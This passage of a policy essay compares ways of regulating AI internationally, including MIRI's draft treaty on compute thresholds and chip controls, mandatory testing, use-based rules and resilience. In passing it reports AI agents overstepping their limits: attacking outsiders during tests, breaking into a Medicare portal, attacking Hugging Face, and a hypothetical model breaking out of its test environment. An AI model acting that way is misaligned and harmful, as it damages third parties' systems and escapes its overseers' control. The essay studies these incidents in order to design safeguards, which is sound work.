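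The main weakness is the tests. Luca Righetti, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, argues that a model probably lacks a dangerous ability if it does badly on a test for it, but is not necessarily dangerous if it does well. A model can answer hard biology questions without being able to guide a novice through making a weapon. Righetti would prefer tests that could persuade anyone, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with a model's help. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead require developers to prove that their models are safe, but they accept that nobody can yet explain how a model reaches its conclusions.

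AISI has acknowledged that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. In July its agents tried to attack outsiders, which shows that testing can also cause accidents. A licensing treaty would therefore need rules for evaluators too.

### A halt enforced through chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, thinks supervision is not enough. It expects that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, would probably kill everyone if developers built it with current methods. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would have the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to do so safely.

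MIRI published the draft in November 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* sets out its thresholds. "Post-training" means further training of a model that already exists.

| Operations used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The developer reports its code and data, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run, and monitors can pause it |
| Over 10²³ in post-training | Banned |
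| Over 10²⁴ in any training | Banned |

These limits are low. Training DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download, took roughly four and five times the maximum computing power, respectively. People could keep using existing models, and the coalition could authorise some specialised training, for example for medicine.

Controlling chips would make the limits enforceable. Each state would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a monitored facility. The H100 is a specialised AI chip made by Nvidia. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might own roughly that many.

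If each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, an unmonitored laboratory with sixteen of them could reach the reporting threshold of 10²² operations in about 18 days. It would need about five years to reach the ban's threshold of 10²⁴. It could go faster by linking its chips with other small clusters, which is one reason the draft would also restrict research on training across scattered chips.

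#### Why the thresholds age

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. The draft cites an estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year, so a model that takes C operations today would take

C / 3ᵗ

operations after t years. An ability that takes 10²⁴ operations now would take about 1.1 × 10²³ in two years and 10²² in a little over four. By then the 16 unmonitored chips could reach it in 18 days instead of five years. Progress can also jump. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, or nearly two years' worth of ordinary progress.

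A licensing threshold also becomes outdated as the computation needed for a given ability falls, so the treaty's parties would have to revise it often. Some researchers suggest doing this every couple of months. Adding Novichok agents to the chemical weapons schedules took 27 months. If revising the threshold took as long, the computation needed for a given ability would fall about twelvefold in the meantime. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could change the main thresholds immediately in an emergency, for up to 30 days.

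To keep limits on computing power from becoming outdated as quickly, MIRI would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. In its draft treaty, MIRI concedes that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argues that a limit on computing power will fail without this ban. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, agrees that a cap on computing power alone would not pause AI development, because data and algorithms would keep improving.

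#### What the halt would cost

The draft acknowledges that the world would lose some of the benefits of better AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections might leak secrets. Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips, and governments would interview researchers about their work. An authoritarian government could abuse powers like these. MIRI replies that the present course is worse because it might leave a handful of people in control of a superintelligence.

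If sanctions and other measures failed, the treaty would also allow a member to launch a cyberattack or military strike on a facility developing superintelligence. A mistaken accusation could therefore start a war. MIRI points out that governments might attack even without a treaty if they felt threatened enough, and that its treaty would at least give them inspections and a way to settle disputes first.

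It is also unclear how the halt would end. Finke looked at past treaties on weapons and the environment, including the Washington Naval Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and found none that set specific criteria for ending the treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Without such criteria, a government that wanted to resume training could say the danger had passed, and its rivals would have no agreed way to check the claim. Finke suggests a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the limit.

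### The September call for testing

In September 2026 a group of governments asked for something much milder. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the text and the first signatories, who were leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. Stanciuc counted 21 countries a day later. They wrote that AI systems had recently been "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems", and they made three requests:

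- companies should accept mandatory testing before deployment, with independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks;
- governments should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents;
- UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain levels of capability.

The call is not binding, sets no threshold and would not prohibit any training. The testing it proposes would happen before deployment, which may be too late. The agents that attacked Hugging Face and broke into the Medicare portal were internal, so a company could have followed a rule that applied only at release and still caused both incidents. Scholefield and colleagues want examinations during development, which would start earlier. The proposed institution would not necessarily stop anything either,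 since the states it brought together could meet without taking action.

Stanciuc notes that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September. The signatories have some influence because they can set conditions for selling AI in their own markets, but they cannot send inspectors into an American or Chinese laboratory. But Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement during his country's coming G20 presidency. In November, in the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), another group of signatories reaffirmed a "common responsibility" for building safe AI.

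### Small models and great powers

Computing power is a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. Researchers have observed that more of it usually makes a general-purpose model more capable, but this is not guaranteed. The model that proposed 40,000 toxic molecules in 2022 was small and specialised, and none of these thresholds would have covered it. Regulators could also consider the quality of the training data or a model's expected abilities, but there is no standard way to measure data quality, and abilities are hard to predict before training.

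The political obstacle may be larger. Emery-Xu and colleagues reviewed arms control treaties since the mid-nineteenth century and found no clear case in which major powers agreed to verified limits on developing a powerful military technology that had no substitute. Several of the countries that gave up biological weapons in 1972 had nuclear weapons, which British analysts had considered a far better deterrent. The 1967 treaty banned placing nuclear weapons in orbit, which few strategists then thought useful. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences that did not yet work well, and the United States withdrew once they looked more promising.

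MIRI lists the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty among its precedents. The treaty capped battleships, which navies valued highly, but navies could still build cruisers and submarines, while a country that gave up advanced AI would have no obvious alternative. The START treaties, which Barnett cites, also differ from controls on AI. By the time the superpowers accepted the treaties' inspections, each had so many warheads that a few more added little, whereas a better AI model might still be worth a great deal.

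This objection is strong against a halt but weaker against licensing, because a country that tests its models can still use them. Emery-Xu and colleagues also see an advantage in companies leading AI development, because governments can bind companies more easily than they can bind each other. They doubt this advantage will last once states recognise how powerful the technology is.

Inspectors can detect a breach faster if a rule forbids every training run above a certain size than if they must separate acceptable uses of computing power from unacceptable ones. This is a reason to prefer development controls where verification matters most. The American officials and scientists who studied nuclear energy in 1946 came to a similar view. They expected attempts to distinguish peaceful from military work to end in disputes that would ruin any treaty, and recommended that an international body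 own the dangerous facilities.

### The case for regulating only uses

People who would regulate only uses argue that harm depends on context. The computer scientist Andrew Ng compares an AI model to an electric motor, which a manufacturer can put in a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Nobody could judge whether the motor is safe without knowing what it will go into.

Tests on a model can also miss failures that appear only in practice. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes a tool from the software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. A distant AI agency would not have discovered this by licensing the tool, so hospitals need their own checks. Model tests are still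 useful, though, because a hospital is just as badly placed to find out whether a model will break out of a test environment.

Another argument against development controls is that they hold back innovation. Testing has a fixed cost, which falls hardest on small firms. If an audit costs $5 million, it adds 5% to the cost of a $100 million model and 50% to that of a $10 million one. If only three companies can afford licences, thousands of products will depend on three models, and a flaw in any of those models will affect many products. Applying the controls only above a high threshold spares small developers, but it also lets a larger number of dangerous models through.

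California's governor, Gavin Newsom, used the argument from context when he vetoed a bill on large models in 2024. He objected that the bill ignored whether a system was being used in a high-risk setting, and that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed the state's transparency law for frontier developers, which also relies on a computing threshold. A politician can evidently oppose strict duties based on model size and still want some duties of that kind.

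Supporters of use-based rules also say that existing law already covers harmful conduct, which is largely true of misuse but much less true of accidents. Fraud is a crime whether the fraudster uses AI or a telephone. But the main hacking offences require intent, and although victims can sue a careless company, they can't recover more than it is worth.

#### Resilience

Another approach is to make society more resilient to harm. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and think it must become central. They expect the pace of AI's effects to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast AI capabilities improve. That would give institutions time to adapt, though they also think those institutions need serious reform.

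Unlike a treaty, resilience works even against people who never signed anything. Better security on the Medicare portal would have stopped an agent from any country, and a careful maintainer stopped AISI's agent from adding malicious code to a public project.

MIRI's draft treaty replies that some attacks, possibly including engineered diseases, are cheap to carry out and too hard to defend against. Even where defence eventually wins, attackers may have a head start. Speed matters because an organisation may take years to adopt AI, and while that delay protects its workers from sudden change, it does not protect the organisation from someone else's AI agent.

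Kapoor and colleagues want a broad set of defences and do not propose that resilience replace all other rules. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025), an earlier article written with forecasters who think superintelligence may come soon, they also supported transparency from developers, independent audits and efforts to prevent AI from improving itself without outside monitoring. People who disagree about how dangerous AI will become can therefore agree on some controls over its development.

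### Four controls compared

| Control | Misuse | Accident risk | Structural risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on uses | Strong where investigators can identify the user, because the ban targets the harmful purpose | Weak, because most accidents happen in permitted uses or before release | Mostly weak, because few structural harms depend on a single use; better for cases such as automated nuclear launch |
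| Safety duties on permitted uses | Partial, because providers must guard against attacks and foreseeable abuse | Strong for listed uses, weak for unlisted uses and for testing | Weak, because the duties make each product safer without changing how many people adopt it |
| Development controls | Partial, because evaluators can find dangerous abilities before release but small models escape | Potentially strong, because the rules can cover training and internal use, but the tests are immature | Strong against races that cut safety, weak on jobs and the gradual loss of human influence |
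| Chip controls | Partial, because they slow the building of new models, but existing ones need few chips to run | Strong against dangers that only larger models pose, weak against models already in use | Partial, because they can slow a race but also concentrate power in the states that control the chips |

### Combining them in one treaty

No control is strong in every column, so a treaty could use all four. It could be a framework convention, like the Council of Europe's AI treaty, but with detailed protocols added later, as Scholefield and colleagues describe. The lawyers José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas advise naming the protocols at the start and setting dates for negotiating them, so that the treaty doesn't stay vague.

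The treaty's main text could ban the use of AI to make weapons of mass destruction or attack critical infrastructure, and require each party to make these uses a crime. One protocol could set safety duties for listed uses, such as running an electricity grid. Another could require tests during the development of large models, and would matter most in the few countries that host their developers. A protocol on chips would need to include the states that make them or house large data centres.

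Suppose a company in a member state starts a training run above the threshold. The chip register shows where the model is being trained, and evaluators examine it halfway through. They find that it can guide a novice through making a toxin and sometimes breaks out of its test environment. The company must fix the breakouts before it lets the model work unsupervised, even internally. It may offer the model only through its own servers and may not publish the weights. An electricity company that installs the model must then check how it handles a faulty sensor. A customer who gets around the filters to plan a poisoning commits a crime. If someone trains a small toxin model on a home computer, the only part of the treaty that applies is the ban on harmful use.

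Governments would need a reason to join. Scholefield and colleagues cite research that found treaties more effective when they dealt with trade or finance and could be enforced. They also describe a proposal for members to restrict trade in AI products with countries that do not meet the standards. A treaty could restrict trade in chips in the same way, which would make membership valuable to any country that wants data centres.

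Emery-Xu and colleagues think the approach with the best historical support is to limit a dangerous technology to a few countries and agree on norms for its use, as states did with nuclear weapons. For AI, that would mean export limits on chips and pledges about uses. This would require less of the major powers than inspections of their own laboratories, and they could begin without everyone's consent. But it would allow only some countries to build advanced AI, and it would do little about accidents in those countries.

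Even MIRI would begin by restricting uses of AI. In the first stage of its suggested path, the United States and China would promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and each would start to track its own chips. They would then tell each other about major training runs, and only later negotiate limits. The early steps require little sacrifice, so the two governments might take them and go no further unless a crisis or public pressure pushes them to.
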